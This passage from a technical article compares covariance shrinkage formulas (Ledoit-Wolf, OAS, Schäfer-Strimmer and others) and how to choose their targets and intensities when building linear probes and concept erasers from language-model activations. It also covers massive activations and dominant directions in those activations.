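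This matters most when n is less than d. A very small γ is then risky, and its effect is very different from that of the pseudo-inverse. With 500 samples and γ = 0.001, the inverse weight is 1,000/τ in the 3,597 missed directions and roughly 0.12/τ in the others. Multiplying δ by this inverse produces a vector that lies almost entirely in the missed directions, which the pseudo-inverse removes. S has no within-class variance in those directions, so all the training texts of one class get nearly the same score, and the probe looks perfect on the texts used to build it.

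The harm this does depends on how many directions are missing. If Σ = I and n = 500, the missing directions hold 88 percent of a vector's squared length, so a tiny γ gives a cosine of 0.94 with the correct direction, while the pseudo-inverse gives 0.33. At n = 3,700, only 397 directions are missing, and the cosine for a tiny γ falls to 0.31.

Ressel and Gardi (2025), in *Linear Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings in Tabular Data Classification*, compared the two approaches on real text. They sorted engineering jobs into three salary classes, using 300-dimensional averages of word vectors rather than language-model activations. Logistic regression on the raw vectors reached 59.2 percent accuracy in cross-validation. Replacing the vectors with two LDA components reduced accuracy to 55.9 percent, and shrinking the covariance with γ near 0.7 raised it again by about two points. Keeping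 only the leading principal components, the eigenvectors with the most variance, never beat the raw vectors.

They then gave the same inputs, along with the other job features, to a decision-tree classifier and tested it on a public leaderboard. Plain LDA lowered accuracy by almost 9 points from a baseline of 74 percent, while LDA with shrinkage raised it by 1 point using only two components. Truncation also improved slightly on the baseline with a suitable number of components. Removing the leading components reduced accuracy, so the high-variance directions held much of the information about salary. Truncation would do worse on a concept whose mean difference lies in low-variance directions.

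### Choosing a target

The choice of target matters most when samples are scarce. In the 4,096-dimensional example with 500 samples, the error after shrinkage is within 3 percent of B. Using a target with B = 0.05 instead of 0.25 would reduce that error from 0.243 to 0.050. Achieving the same reduction without changing the target would take tens of thousands more samples.

**The scaled identity** needs only the average variance of Σ, and rotating the activations doesn't change the method. It is a poor approximation when the true variances are very unequal, but whether that harms a probe depends on where the class means differ. Friedman (1988) tested this in *Regularized Discriminant Analysis* with simulations of three Gaussian classes and 40 training samples in total. His method shrinks each class covariance towards the pooled one and then towards a scaled identity. It picks both intensities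 by cross-validation, which tests each training sample with a classifier built from the others. The table gives the proportion of new samples each method misclassified. Guessing would give 0.67.

| True covariances | LDA, d = 10 | Friedman, d = 10 | LDA, d = 40 | Friedman, d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity for every class | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 1, 2 and 3 times the identity | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
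| Variances from 1 to 100, means differ in strong directions | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Variances from 1 to 100, means differ in weak directions | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

The last two rows use the same covariance matrix, so the scaled identity is equally wrong in both. Shrinkage inflates the variance of weak directions, which makes the classifier rely on them less. This does little harm when the means differ mainly in strong directions. When they differ mainly in weak directions, it suppresses the useful ones, and ordinary LDA is slightly better until samples are scarce. Frobenius error can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't depend on δ.

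LDA's errors at d = 40 also show the danger of a tiny ridge. Forty samples in three classes leave at most 37 nonzero eigenvalues, and Friedman replaced the zeros with a number just large enough to allow inversion. The classifier then relied almost entirely on the 3 directions whose eigenvalues had been zero.

Shrinking toward **the diagonal of S** keeps the variance of each coordinate and shrinks only the covariances. With 500 Gaussian samples, each variance has a standard error of about 6 percent, so the target is accurate if the coordinates are uncorrelated. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the diagonal alone has an error of 0.005 if the eigenvectors of Σ lie along the coordinate axes. If the eigenvectors are randomly oriented, every coordinate has a variance close to 1, and the diagonal is hardly better than the scaled identity. The diagonal is also inaccurate when there are strong correlations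 across many coordinates. Unlike shrinking toward the scaled identity, shrinking toward the diagonal generally gives the estimate different eigenvectors from those of S.

Friedman notes that standardising every coordinate before shrinking towards the identity is equivalent to using this target. He suggests that within-class standard deviations are a more natural scale than overall ones, which also reflect the differences between class means.

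**A covariance pooled over classes** is a useful target when estimating a separate matrix for each class. It uses more samples than any single class covariance, but it becomes less accurate the more the classes' covariances differ. In the second row of Friedman's table, the three class covariances are scaled identities of different sizes, so a scaled identity fitted to each class has the right shape, while pooling averages the sizes. His cross-validation gave the pooled matrix an average weight of 0.04 at d = 40. The pooled matrix also may not be invertible, because the pooled sample can still be smaller than d. For an ordinary two-class LDA probe, S is already the pooled matrix, so this target adds nothing unless the pool includes texts for other concepts.

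**A covariance from a large unlabelled corpus** can include correlations and unequal variances that the labelled sample is too small to reveal. Friedman allows any invertible matrix M as a target, rescaled to have the same trace as the estimate it replaces. To shrink towards M, one can whiten the activations with M, shrink towards a scaled identity, and transform back, although this sets the scale of the target slightly differently. If the corpus is separate from the labelled texts, M is independent of the errors in S, as the derivation of γ requires.

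The corpus target fails when the corpus activations vary differently from the labelled ones. A researcher can check for this by comparing the two variances along the leading eigenvectors of M. Because these directions don't depend on the labelled sample, 500 texts should give each variance with a standard error of about 6 percent if the data are Gaussian, and differences of two or three times that size can arise by chance. Agreement along a few strong directions doesn't show that the variances match along the weak ones.

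A corpus covariance also includes variance due to the concept, because some texts contain the concept and others do not. If the means of these two groups differ by the same δ as in the labelled texts, this variance adds a multiple of δδᵀ to the target. The added term shortens the product of the inverse covariance and δ but doesn't change its direction, so it only rescales a probe.

### From Stein to Ledoit and Wolf

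Shrinkage was first used to estimate means. Suppose a statistician measures several unrelated quantities once each, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The natural estimate is the vector of measurements x. In 1956, Stein showed that with three or more quantities, multiplying x by 1 − b/(a + ‖x‖²), for a suitable small b and large a, lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. In 1961, James and Stein simplified the factor to 1 − (k − 2)/‖x‖² for k quantities. With either factor, individual estimates can still get worse.

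Statisticians then applied the same reasoning to eigenvalues. In *Multivariate Empirical Bayes and Estimation of Covariance Matrices*, Efron and Morris (1974) pulled the sample eigenvalues towards a central value. They proved that, for Gaussian data, the result is more accurate than any constant multiple of S under an error measure derived from the problem of estimating means. The general reason for this approach, which Takemura gave in 1984, is that the eigenvalues of S are more spread out than the true ones.

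Friedman (1989) chose the intensities by cross-validated classification error because existing methods used error measures unrelated to how often a classifier makes mistakes, and nearly all of those methods required S to have an inverse. This criterion suits a probe better than Frobenius error does, but it requires labelled examples, and the resulting intensities are specific to one classification task.

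Ledoit and Wolf returned to estimating the matrix itself, without assuming Gaussian data or more samples than dimensions. In 1980, Haff had proposed a weighted average of S and the identity, with weights that depended only on n and d. Ledoit and Wolf instead estimate the weights from the data, so the weights can vary with how unequal the variances are. In a simulation with 20 dimensions and 40 samples, Haff's formula put 98 percent of the weight on S and reduced the error of S by 4.7 percent, while Ledoit and Wolf's reduced it by 49.3 percent. Two methods that adjust the eigenvalues individually, one due to Stein and Haff and the other designed to minimise the worst-case error, reduced it by 42.7 and 40.0 percent.

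The true covariance in that simulation had τ = 1 and B = 0.5. The Gaussian formula for V gives 0.54, which matches the observed error of S. With that V, the best possible error after shrinkage is 0.26. Ledoit and Wolf's estimate had an error of 0.27, so estimating γ from only 40 samples added about 0.01 to the error.

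## Estimating the shrinkage intensity from the data

The best intensity for the target τI is γ = V/(V + B), where V is the expected squared error of S and B is the squared distance from the target to Σ. Both depend on the unknown Σ, but their sum can be estimated directly. S differs from the target partly because S is wrong and partly because Σ really does differ from the target. These two contributions are uncorrelated, so the expected squared distance between S and the target is V + B. Its sample value is D/d, where

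D = tr S² − (tr S)²/d.

Here tr S² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of S, so no eigenvalues are needed.

That leaves V. S is the average of n matrices xxᵀ, one for each activation vector x with the mean subtracted, so V is the variance of one such matrix divided by n (and by d). If W is an estimate of E‖xxᵀ − Σ‖², the estimated intensity is

γ = W/(nD),

with any value above 1 replaced by 1. The main formulas for the scaled-identity target differ only in W.

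### Ledoit and Wolf's formula

Ledoit and Wolf estimate W from how far each xxᵀ lies from the average of them all:

W = (1/n) Σₖ ‖xₖxₖᵀ − S‖² = q − tr S²,

where q is the average of ‖x‖⁴ over the sample. The second form follows from multiplying out the square.

This formula works for non-Gaussian data because q measures how much the vectors' lengths vary. Ledoit and Wolf prove that, for large n and d, V is close to c(τ² + θ²), where θ² is the variance of ‖x‖²/d across vectors. For Gaussian data θ² is usually negligible, but if some texts produce much longer activation vectors than others, it can equal or exceed τ². S is then less accurate than a Gaussian formula would predict, and the best γ is higher.

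Their proof requires finite eighth moments, since the variance of an average of fourth powers involves eighth powers. It also requires c to stay bounded as n and d grow, and products of different uncorrelated coordinates to be nearly uncorrelated with each other. Under these conditions, no other weighted combination of S and the identity has a lower expected error in the limit, even if its weights are chosen with knowledge of Σ.

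The code in scikit-learn's *_shrunk_covariance.py* matches the formula. It computes the sum of ‖x‖⁴ by adding up the entries of a d by d matrix of products of squared coordinates, which takes about nd² operations. Squaring each vector's ‖x‖² and adding up the results gives the same number in about nd operations.

### Gaussian formulas that need only S and n

For Gaussian data, E‖xxᵀ − Σ‖² equals (tr Σ)² + tr(Σ²), so estimating it does not require measuring the lengths of individual vectors. *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation* (Chen, Wiesel and colleagues, 2009) derives two estimates of γ from this fact.

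The first is a refinement of Ledoit and Wolf's formula. If the data are Gaussian with a known mean, S contains everything the sample can reveal about Σ. Two samples with the same S can still have different values of q, and this difference is pure noise. The Rao–Blackwell theorem states that averaging an estimator over all samples with the same S never increases its expected error. Chen and colleagues show that the average of q, given S, is

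n/(n + 2) · [2 tr S² + (tr S)²].

Substituting this for q gives the Rao–Blackwellised Ledoit–Wolf intensity:

γ = [(n − 2)/n · tr S² + (tr S)²] / [(n + 2)D].

*Random Matrix Derived Shrinkage of Spectral Precision Matrices* (2014) extends the same step to complex-valued data and notes that it is valid whether n is above or below d.

The second estimate is called Oracle Approximating Shrinkage (OAS). An oracle here is the best γ computed from the true Σ. Chen and colleagues start with a guess at Σ, compute the γ that would be best if the guess were right, shrink S by that amount, and use the result as the next guess. They prove that these steps converge to the same value from any starting γ between 0 and 1:

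γ = [(1 − 2/d) tr S² + (tr S)²] / [(n + 1 − 2/d)D].

The 2/d terms appear because τ is itself estimated from S. The scikit-learn implementation omits them on the grounds that they make no difference when d is large, which is true for activations. But the example in its documentation has d = 2, and the library returns an intensity of 0.0195 where the published formula would give about 0.012.

If the 2/d terms are dropped, OAS can also be derived without iteration. For Gaussian data, tr S² overestimates tr(Σ²) by a known amount, and correcting for this gives the estimate [n tr S² − (tr S)²]/(n + 1). Substituting this estimate for tr(Σ²) and tr S for tr Σ in the Gaussian expression for W gives scikit-learn's formula exactly.

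In simulations with 100 dimensions and 6 to 30 samples, Chen and colleagues found that OAS came very close to the oracle and clearly beat the other two formulas when n was small. The Rao–Blackwellised formula improved only slightly on Ledoit and Wolf's, but it beat OAS in one case with 20 samples and strong long-range correlations. The mean squared errors there were 472.8 for the Rao–Blackwellised formula, 475.3 for OAS, 475.6 for Ledoit and Wolf's, and 429.0 for the oracle. Chen and colleagues suspect that OAS loses only when Σ is far from a multiple of the identity, and suggest that another target would then be more suitable.

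### Separate weights on S and the target

Bodnar, Gupta and Parolya (2013), in *On the Strong Convergence of the Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator*, allow any fixed positive definite target M and don't require the two weights to add up to 1. Their estimate is αS + βM, with

α = 1 − (tr S)² tr(M²) / (n[tr(S²) tr(M²) − (tr SM)²]),

β = (1 − α) · tr(SM)/tr(M²).

The ratio tr(SM)/tr(M²) is the multiple of M that lies closest to S. The formula therefore sets the scale of the target automatically, which is convenient when M is the covariance of a large unlabelled corpus. If M is a multiple of the identity, the rescaled target is τI and the two weights add up to 1 after all. The intensity is then

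γ = (tr S)²/(nD),

so W is simply (tr S)². The software library that accompanies LEACE uses this version.

The derivation lets d and n grow together at a fixed ratio. It assumes that the activations are a linear transformation of independent coordinates, which keeps ‖x‖² nearly constant from one vector to the next, so θ² vanishes and q is unnecessary. The data need not be Gaussian, and slightly more than four finite moments are enough. Bodnar and colleagues also limit how fast the largest eigenvalue of Σ can grow with d, and a dominant direction in the activations could violate that limit.

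They state that their weight on S is always positive, while Ledoit and Wolf's can reach 0. Their weight is positive in the limit but not in every sample. With n perpendicular vectors of equal length and n less than d, the formula gives γ = d/(d − n), which is greater than 1. S then gets a negative weight, and the estimate becomes singular. Capping γ at 1 prevents both problems.

Their simulations used covariances with eigenvalues of 0.1, 5 and 10 in equal numbers. With the identity as target, their formula did not perform significantly differently from Ledoit and Wolf's at c = 1/3 or c = 2. A target that shared the true eigenvectors and roughly reflected the three groups of eigenvalues improved the results by about 40 percent at c = 1/3 and 20 percent at c = 2. A good target therefore mattered far more than the choice of formula.

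### The formulas compared on one sample

Suppose 500 activation vectors of dimension d = 4,096 have tr S = 4,096 and tr S² = 200,000. Then τ = 1 and D = 200,000 − 4,096 = 195,904. The third column repeats the calculation for 10 vectors with tr S² = 1,900,000.

| Formula | γ, n = 500 | γ, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rao–Blackwellised Ledoit–Wolf | 0.1726 | 0.804 |
| OAS, as published | 0.1730 | 0.896 |
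| OAS, scikit-learn | 0.1730 | 0.896 |
| Bodnar and colleagues | 0.1713 | 0.885 |

With 500 samples the choice hardly matters. The highest and lowest values correspond to ridges of 0.209τ and 0.207τ.

With 10 samples, the Rao–Blackwellised value is about a tenth lower than the others. This bias comes from the Ledoit–Wolf formula, which uses the distance of each xxᵀ from S, the average of the same matrices. The distances are therefore too short, and the estimate of V is too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n on average. With a single vector, S equals xxᵀ and W is 0, so the Ledoit–Wolf and Rao–Blackwellised formulas apply no shrinkage when it is most needed, while OAS gives γ = 1.

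Ledoit and Wolf's own formula can't go in the table because it depends on q. For Gaussian data it would average 0.1726 across samples with this S. It would give 0.169 if all 500 vectors had the same length, and 0.34 if their squared lengths had a standard deviation equal to their mean, while the formulas in the table would stay at 0.17. Comparing q with (tr S)² is therefore a quick test of whether the Gaussian formulas are safe to use. The two are close when the lengths are nearly constant.

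Fixed rules can give intensities much further from the optimum. Schäfer and Strimmer (2005), in *A Shrinkage Approach to Large-Scale Covariance Matrix Estimation*, mention an earlier proposal to set γ = 2/(n + 2), which gives 0.004 for 500 samples, whatever the number of dimensions. Scikit-learn's class for shrinkage with a fixed intensity defaults to 0.1.

All of these formulas treat the mean as known. For a within-class covariance computed from two estimated class means, n − 2 replaces n under Gaussian theory, both in the formulas and as the divisor of S. This raises the OAS value only from 0.1730 to 0.1737 with 500 texts, but can raise it by up to 22 percent with 10. In every case n must be the number of independent vectors, and vectors from neighbouring tokens are not independent.

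### A formula for the diagonal target

Schäfer and Strimmer work with gene-expression data, where d is also much larger than n. They apply the shrinkage to the correlations r between coordinates, with intensity

γ = Σ Var(rᵢⱼ) / Σ rᵢⱼ²,

where both sums run over all pairs of different coordinates and Var(rᵢⱼ) is the estimated sampling variance of a correlation. The documentation of covar, a Python package that implements the method, writes this variance out. For each pair, it multiplies the two coordinates' deviations in every sample, sums the squared deviations of these products from their average w̄ᵢⱼ, and rescales:

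Var(rᵢⱼ) = n / [(n − 1)³ sᵢ²sⱼ²] · Σₖ (wₖᵢⱼ − w̄ᵢⱼ)²,

where wₖᵢⱼ is the product for sample k and sᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i.

The formula simplifies when the true correlations are small. Each estimated correlation then has a variance of about 1/n, and if the true correlations have a root mean square of ρ, γ is about 1/(1 + nρ²). With 500 samples, γ is about 0.17 for ρ = 0.1 and 0.69 for ρ = 0.03.

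Like Ledoit and Wolf's formula, this one doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution. But Schäfer and Strimmer object that Ledoit and Wolf require only consistency, which guarantees accuracy as the sample size grows without limit but may not help with a small sample. Schäfer and Strimmer replace each unknown variance with an unbiased estimate, which removes the (n − 1)/n error. If the estimated intensity falls outside the range from 0 to 1, they set it to the nearer endpoint.

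Working with correlations also makes γ independent of the units of each coordinate. But with the scaled-identity target, multiplying one coordinate by 100 changes τ, D and the intensity.

### What a streaming tool can compute

Storing 4.2 million activation vectors of length 4,096 at 4 bytes per number takes about 69 gigabytes, while S takes 67 megabytes. A tool that processes activations in batches can avoid storing all the vectors by keeping only the count, the running mean and the running sum of products. At the end, it can compute tr S and tr S² from S and apply OAS, the Rao–Blackwellised formula or the formula of Bodnar and colleagues.

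Ledoit and Wolf's formula needs a little more. The fourth powers in q must use deviations from the final mean μ, which the tool doesn't know until the end. But multiplying out ‖x − μ‖⁴ gives

Σ‖x − μ‖⁴ = Σ‖x‖⁴ − 4μᵀ(Σ‖x‖²x) + 4μᵀ(Σxxᵀ)μ + 2‖μ‖²Σ‖x‖² − 3n‖μ‖⁴.

The tool already has everything here except Σ‖x‖⁴, a single number, and Σ‖x‖²x, a vector of length d. At d = 4,096 that is 4,097 more numbers. If the mean is large compared with the spread, the terms nearly cancel and rounding errors become serious. Subtracting the mean of the first batch from every vector before summing is safer.

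For a within-class covariance, the third term requires a separate Σxxᵀ for each class, which doubles the storage for two classes. The diagonal target also needs at least one more d by d matrix in a single pass, for the sums of xᵢ²xⱼ². A second pass over the texts avoids this matrix, because the standard deviations are known by then and each vector can be standardised before its fourth-order terms are summed.

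With only a few hundred labelled texts, the researcher can skip all of this, store the vectors, and compute tr S² from their n by n matrix of inner products. For 500 texts, this takes about an eighth as much computation as forming S.

### Covariance error and task error

These formulas all minimise the expected squared error of the covariance matrix, but probes and erasers use its inverse or inverse square root, and often only in one direction. Errors in small variances distort the inverse most, yet squared error gives them no extra weight. It also does not depend on δ.

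The cost of this mismatch can be calculated for the earlier example in which half of the 4,096 variances are 0.5 and half are 1.5. With 8,192 samples, the intensity that minimises covariance error is 0.67. Suppose that δ is known exactly and a probe uses w = (S + λI)⁻¹δ. A natural measure of the probe is its separation, the distance between the class means along w divided by the within-class standard deviation along w. For large n and d, random matrix theory gives the squared separation, as a fraction of the best possible, as

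[δᵀ(Σ + κI)⁻¹δ]² (1 − f/n) / [δᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where f = tr[Σ²(Σ + κI)⁻²] and κ is the solution of λ = κ(1 − tr[Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹]/n). The factor 1 − f/n is the loss from noise in S, and the rest is the loss from bias. The table gives the separation itself as a fraction of the best.

| Where the class means differ | γ = 0 | γ = 0.67 | γ = 1 | Best γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in directions with the same variance | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1 |
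| Equally in both halves | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

The best intensity for the probe does depend on δ, and it isn't 0.67 in either row. But using 0.67 loses only 2 percent of the separation in the first row and about 0.2 percent in the second, while using S alone loses 29 and 22 percent. The objection is therefore correct in principle but matters little when the true variances are only moderately unequal. It matters much more when one direction dominates, because B is then so large that the formulas give a very small γ.

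Experiments on tasks that use the inverse also favour shrinkage. Chen and colleagues tested their formulas on the Capon beamformer, which combines the signals from several antennas to pick out one source. Its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹a, where a is the known pattern that the source produces across the antennas. An LDA probe has the same form, with δ in place of a. With 10 antennas, two interfering signals and 10 to 60 samples, OAS improved the ratio of signal to interference and noise by up to 1 decibel (about 26 percent) over Ledoit and Wolf's formula, with the greatest gains at the fewest samples. Building a probe is harder than this test because δ has to be estimated.

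Schäfer and Strimmer estimated partial correlations, which are computed from the entries of the inverse covariance matrix, for 100 simulated genes and 10 to 200 samples. Inverting the shrunk matrix gave more accurate estimates than using the pseudo-inverse at every sample size. The pseudo-inverse had its largest errors at 100 samples, where n = d, and the shrunk estimate had no such peak.

Neither experiment shows that these intensities are best for the inverse. Ledoit and Wolf's guarantee about inversion is only that the condition number of their estimate stays bounded if that of Σ does and the whitened coordinates are independent and identically distributed. This keeps the inverse from growing without bound, but doesn't make it accurate.

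### Aiming at the inverse

One alternative is to minimise the error of the inverse itself. *Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator for Large Dimensional Precision Matrix* (2013) applies linear shrinkage to the precision matrix (the inverse covariance). The loss then matches the quantity in use, but squared error in the inverse depends mostly on the directions with the least variance, since these have the largest inverse eigenvalues. A probe gains little from accuracy in those directions if its class means differ in high-variance directions. Inverting S also amplifies its noise before S⁻¹ is averaged with a target, whereas adding a ridge to S before inversion limits the amplification.

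Ledoit and Wolf, in *Quadratic Shrinkage for Large Covariance Matrices*, keep the eigenvectors of S but shrink its inverse eigenvalues towards two targets instead of one. The weights are quadratic functions of c, and one target dominates when c is moderate, the other when c is high. They report that the extra target lets the method outperform linear shrinkage. As in all the methods above, the weights are chosen without using δ.

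### Tuning on the task

Cross-validation takes δ into account. A researcher divides the labelled texts into, say, five parts and lists candidate intensities. For each part, they compute δ and S from the other four, build a probe at every intensity, and score each probe on the part left out. They then choose the intensity with the best average score and refit on all the texts. Contrasting versions of the same sentence should stay in the same part, or the held-out texts won't be independent of the training texts.

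Schäfer and Strimmer prefer a formula partly because they consider cross-validation computationally very intensive. With the scaled-identity target, however, one eigendecomposition per fold is enough for every intensity, because changing the intensity changes only the eigenvalues.

The larger problem is the number of labels needed. If a probe classifies 80 percent of 500 held-out texts correctly, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. Comparing two intensities on the same texts is somewhat more precise, but still couldn't distinguish 0.58 from 0.67 in the second row of the table above. With only 10 positive examples, each one changes the measured detection rate by 10 percentage points. The separation between the class means changes more smoothly than accuracy because it uses the size of every score, and a streaming tool can compute it from the mean and covariance of each part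 without storing the activations.

Cross-validation is therefore best at catching large errors in γ. A sensible grid includes the formula's value and spaces the ridge widely, for example at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 times τ. These ridges correspond to intensities of about 0.01, 0.09, 0.5, 0.91 and 0.99. If the scores are close, the formula's value is as good a choice as any. If a much larger intensity clearly does better, the formula has probably failed. The intensity at which probes do best on activations has to be found by experiment.

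An intensity tuned for a probe may not suit an eraser built from the same activations. To tune for the eraser, a researcher can erase the concept from the activations of held-out texts at each intensity, then measure how well a newly trained probe recovers the concept and how far the erasure moved the activations. Training the new probe requires another set of labelled texts, whereas OAS requires none.

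## Dominant directions, heavy tails and correlated tokens

The formulas for γ assume independent samples, but tokens from the same text are correlated. The formulas also minimise a squared error in which the largest variances count most, and in language-model activations one direction can hold most of the variance and so dominate that error. A few tokens also have activation vectors hundreds of times longer than the rest, which makes the variances hard to estimate.

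### Enormous values in a few coordinates

In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few tokens. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) use an earlier definition of these massive activations, which requires the largest value to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. They found none in OLMo-2-7B, but the values in Gemma-3 models overflowed a 16-bit number format with a maximum of about 65,500. The affected tokens are usually the first token of a text, punctuation, or words such as "and" and "of".

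Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace how the values arise. One or two early blocks add them, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and late blocks cancel them. In Qwen3 8B they appear at layer 7 and disappear in the last two of its 36 layers, so they are present in all the middle layers, where researchers often place probes. The affected coordinates rise together in nearly fixed proportions, so they form a single direction. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, find that one input coordinate of the responsible feed-forward block controls whether a token develops the values.

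A single token with very large activations can dominate the covariance of a whole text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports tokens amplified to hundreds or thousands of times the level of others. If the first vector is 100 times as long as each of 199 others, it holds 98 percent of their total squared length. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the leading direction must hold at least that share. The theorem applies to vectors before the mean is subtracted, but subtracting the mean of 200 tokens removes only 0.5 percent of the first token's contribution.

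Whether the problem appears depends on which tokens a researcher samples. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, collected activations at individual words. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few principal components explained 95 percent of the variance. The largest activation values were about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a huge first-token vector in the same Llama model. Llama's largest values probably occur at the marker that opens every text, which a sample of words leaves out.

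*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) describes last-layer coordinates that are extreme for most inputs. Most of these coordinates are not outliers in earlier layers. Leaving out particular tokens would not remove them. Their effect on S depends on how much they change from token to token, because a coordinate that is large but nearly constant has little variance.

Small samples can also make the variance look more concentrated than it is. Using 4,096 tokens, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that the vectors a single Llama layer adds cluster in about 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions. With as many tokens as dimensions, the leading 800 sample directions would hold about half the variance even if all the true variances were equal.

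### How one direction switches off the shrinkage

Suppose the activations have variance 10,000 in one direction and 1 in each of the other 4,095, and a researcher has 500 independent Gaussian samples. A coordinate that equals about 1,400 at the first token of every 200-token text and 0 elsewhere has a variance of roughly 10,000. The average variance τ is 3.44. The error V of the sample covariance is 146, and the squared distance B from the target to Σ is 24,403. The best intensity is therefore 146/(146 + 24,403), or about 0.006.

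S has no variance in 3,597 directions, so the shrunk estimate gives each of them a variance of γτ, or about 0.02. Their true variance is 1, so the inverse of the estimate is about 49 times too large in those directions. Without the dominant direction, the best γ would be 1 and every variance would be correct.

The best compromise leaves S almost unchanged because replacing the largest variance, 10,000, with 3.44 would add about 100 million to the total squared error. The squared sampling errors in all the entries of S add up to only about 600,000.

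The table repeats the calculation for other values of the dominant variance.

| Dominant variance | Best γ | Variance given to unseen directions (truth: 1) | Inverse too large by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.064 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 0.0059 | 0.020 | 49 |
| 100,000 | 0.0042 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0040 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0040 | 9.7 | 0.1 |

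The value 10,000 is close to the worst case. At larger values, γ levels off at 2/n while τ keeps growing, so the unseen directions get more variance again, and too much once the value passes a million.

How much this hurts depends on the tool. Whitening would magnify the unseen directions by a factor of 7. A probe whose class means differ only in the background directions would perform about as well as the earlier probe with equal variances and a tiny γ. It would be barely affected at n = 500, but at n = 3,700 its cosine with the correct direction would fall to 0.37.

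Bartz and Müller show in *Generalizing Analytic Shrinkage for Arbitrary Covariance Structures* that the problem is general. Ledoit and Wolf's proof requires the largest eigenvalue to grow no faster than the fourth root of d, but Bartz and Müller found that it grew in proportion to d in stock returns, handwritten digits, spoken letters and recordings of brain activity. They prove that the formula still estimates the best γ accurately in such cases, but that the best γ tends to zero. Estimating γ better therefore can't solve the problem.

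Bartz and Müller also trained LDA on 427 features from 61 scalp electrodes and added artificial noise to one electrode. As the noise increased, the accuracy of LDA with standard shrinkage fell from 92.4 to 73.8 percent, while plain LDA stayed at 92.3 percent. They attribute the fall to the effect of the noise on the shrinkage intensity. But if the noise had only reduced the intensity to zero, the accuracy would have matched that of plain LDA. The drop better fits the case at the bottom of the table, where a huge variance inflates τ and the other directions get too much shrinkage.

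### Leaving out, rescaling or exempting the strong directions

The simplest remedy is to leave out the tokens with massive activations. This loses little information, because the values hardly depend on the text. When Owen and colleagues replaced the massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B with their averages, the model's perplexity on WikiText stayed at 5.13. Setting the activations to zero raised the perplexity to almost 9,000. An edit estimated without these tokens should therefore also skip those tokens when the model runs.

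Dropping only the first token may not be enough. If a probe uses the last token of each text, that token will often be a full stop, which can also have a massive activation. Comparing the lengths of the activation vectors reveals such cases.

Standardising every coordinate, which is equivalent to shrinking towards the diagonal, works when the dominant direction lies along one coordinate or a few. If three coordinates spike together, they still form a direction with variance 3 after standardising, which is harmless. But if the dominant direction is spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, each one has a variance of about 3.4, and standardising only changes the overall scale. Standardising also reduces the ordinary variation in a spiking coordinate. If the coordinate's standard deviation is 100, variation of size 1 becomes 0.01, and any shrinkage then hides whatever information it carried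 about the concept.

Bartz and Müller propose leaving the leading eigenvector of S unchanged and shrinking only in the directions perpendicular to it. In the central example, the leading sample eigenvector is within 2 degrees of the true one. The variances in the remaining directions are nearly equal, so the γ for those directions is close to 1 and the unseen directions get a variance close to 1. The estimate therefore keeps the strong direction. Deleting leading components from the data would discard it, and Ressel and Gardi lost accuracy when they deleted such components.

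The method decides how many directions to exempt by estimating whether each exemption reduces the error. In the electrode experiment it exempted about three, and accuracy stayed near 93 percent at every noise level. With 1,200 US stocks and windows of 150 days, c was 8, but the standard formula still gave an intensity of 0.09. Exempting one or two directions raised the intensity to 0.75 and reduced portfolio risk by 14 percent. For spoken letters with 500 training examples, the gain was smaller, from 88.9 percent accuracy with standard shrinkage to 89.7 percent with exemptions.

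Exempting too many directions from shrinkage makes the covariance estimate worse, because the extra directions are partly noise and should have been shrunk. An exempted direction also keeps its inflated sample variance. This inflation hardly matters for a direction with a variance of 10,000, but it matters for weaker ones, such as the earlier direction with a variance of 10.

In later work on brain recordings, *Covariance shrinkage for autocorrelated data*, Bartz and Müller used a lighter variant. They reduced the five largest variances to the size of the sixth, but only while computing γ. Their target was the average covariance of other people's recordings, which can share the strong directions. Using this variant with the scaled identity as the target would be a mistake, because an intensity near 1, applied to the whole matrix, would reduce the dominant variance in the central example from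 10,000 to about 3.4 and raise the background from 1 to about the same value.

### A separate correction for each eigenvalue

Nonlinear shrinkage keeps the eigenvectors of S but replaces each eigenvalue separately, so the dominant direction no longer affects the variance estimates for the others. Under squared error, the best replacement for the eigenvalue of a sample eigenvector u is uᵀΣu, the true variance along u. In the central example, this is about 9,992 for the leading eigenvector and 1 for nearly all the others, including those whose sample variance is zero.

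Σ is unknown, but researchers can estimate these variances from held-out samples. They can compute the eigenvectors from 450 of 500 texts, measure the variance of the other 50 along each eigenvector, and repeat with a different 50 until every text has been held out once. Each estimate has a standard error of about 6 percent for Gaussian data, and averaging over neighbouring eigenvalues reduces this error. Analytic versions estimate the same variances from c and the density of the sample eigenvalues, without refitting.

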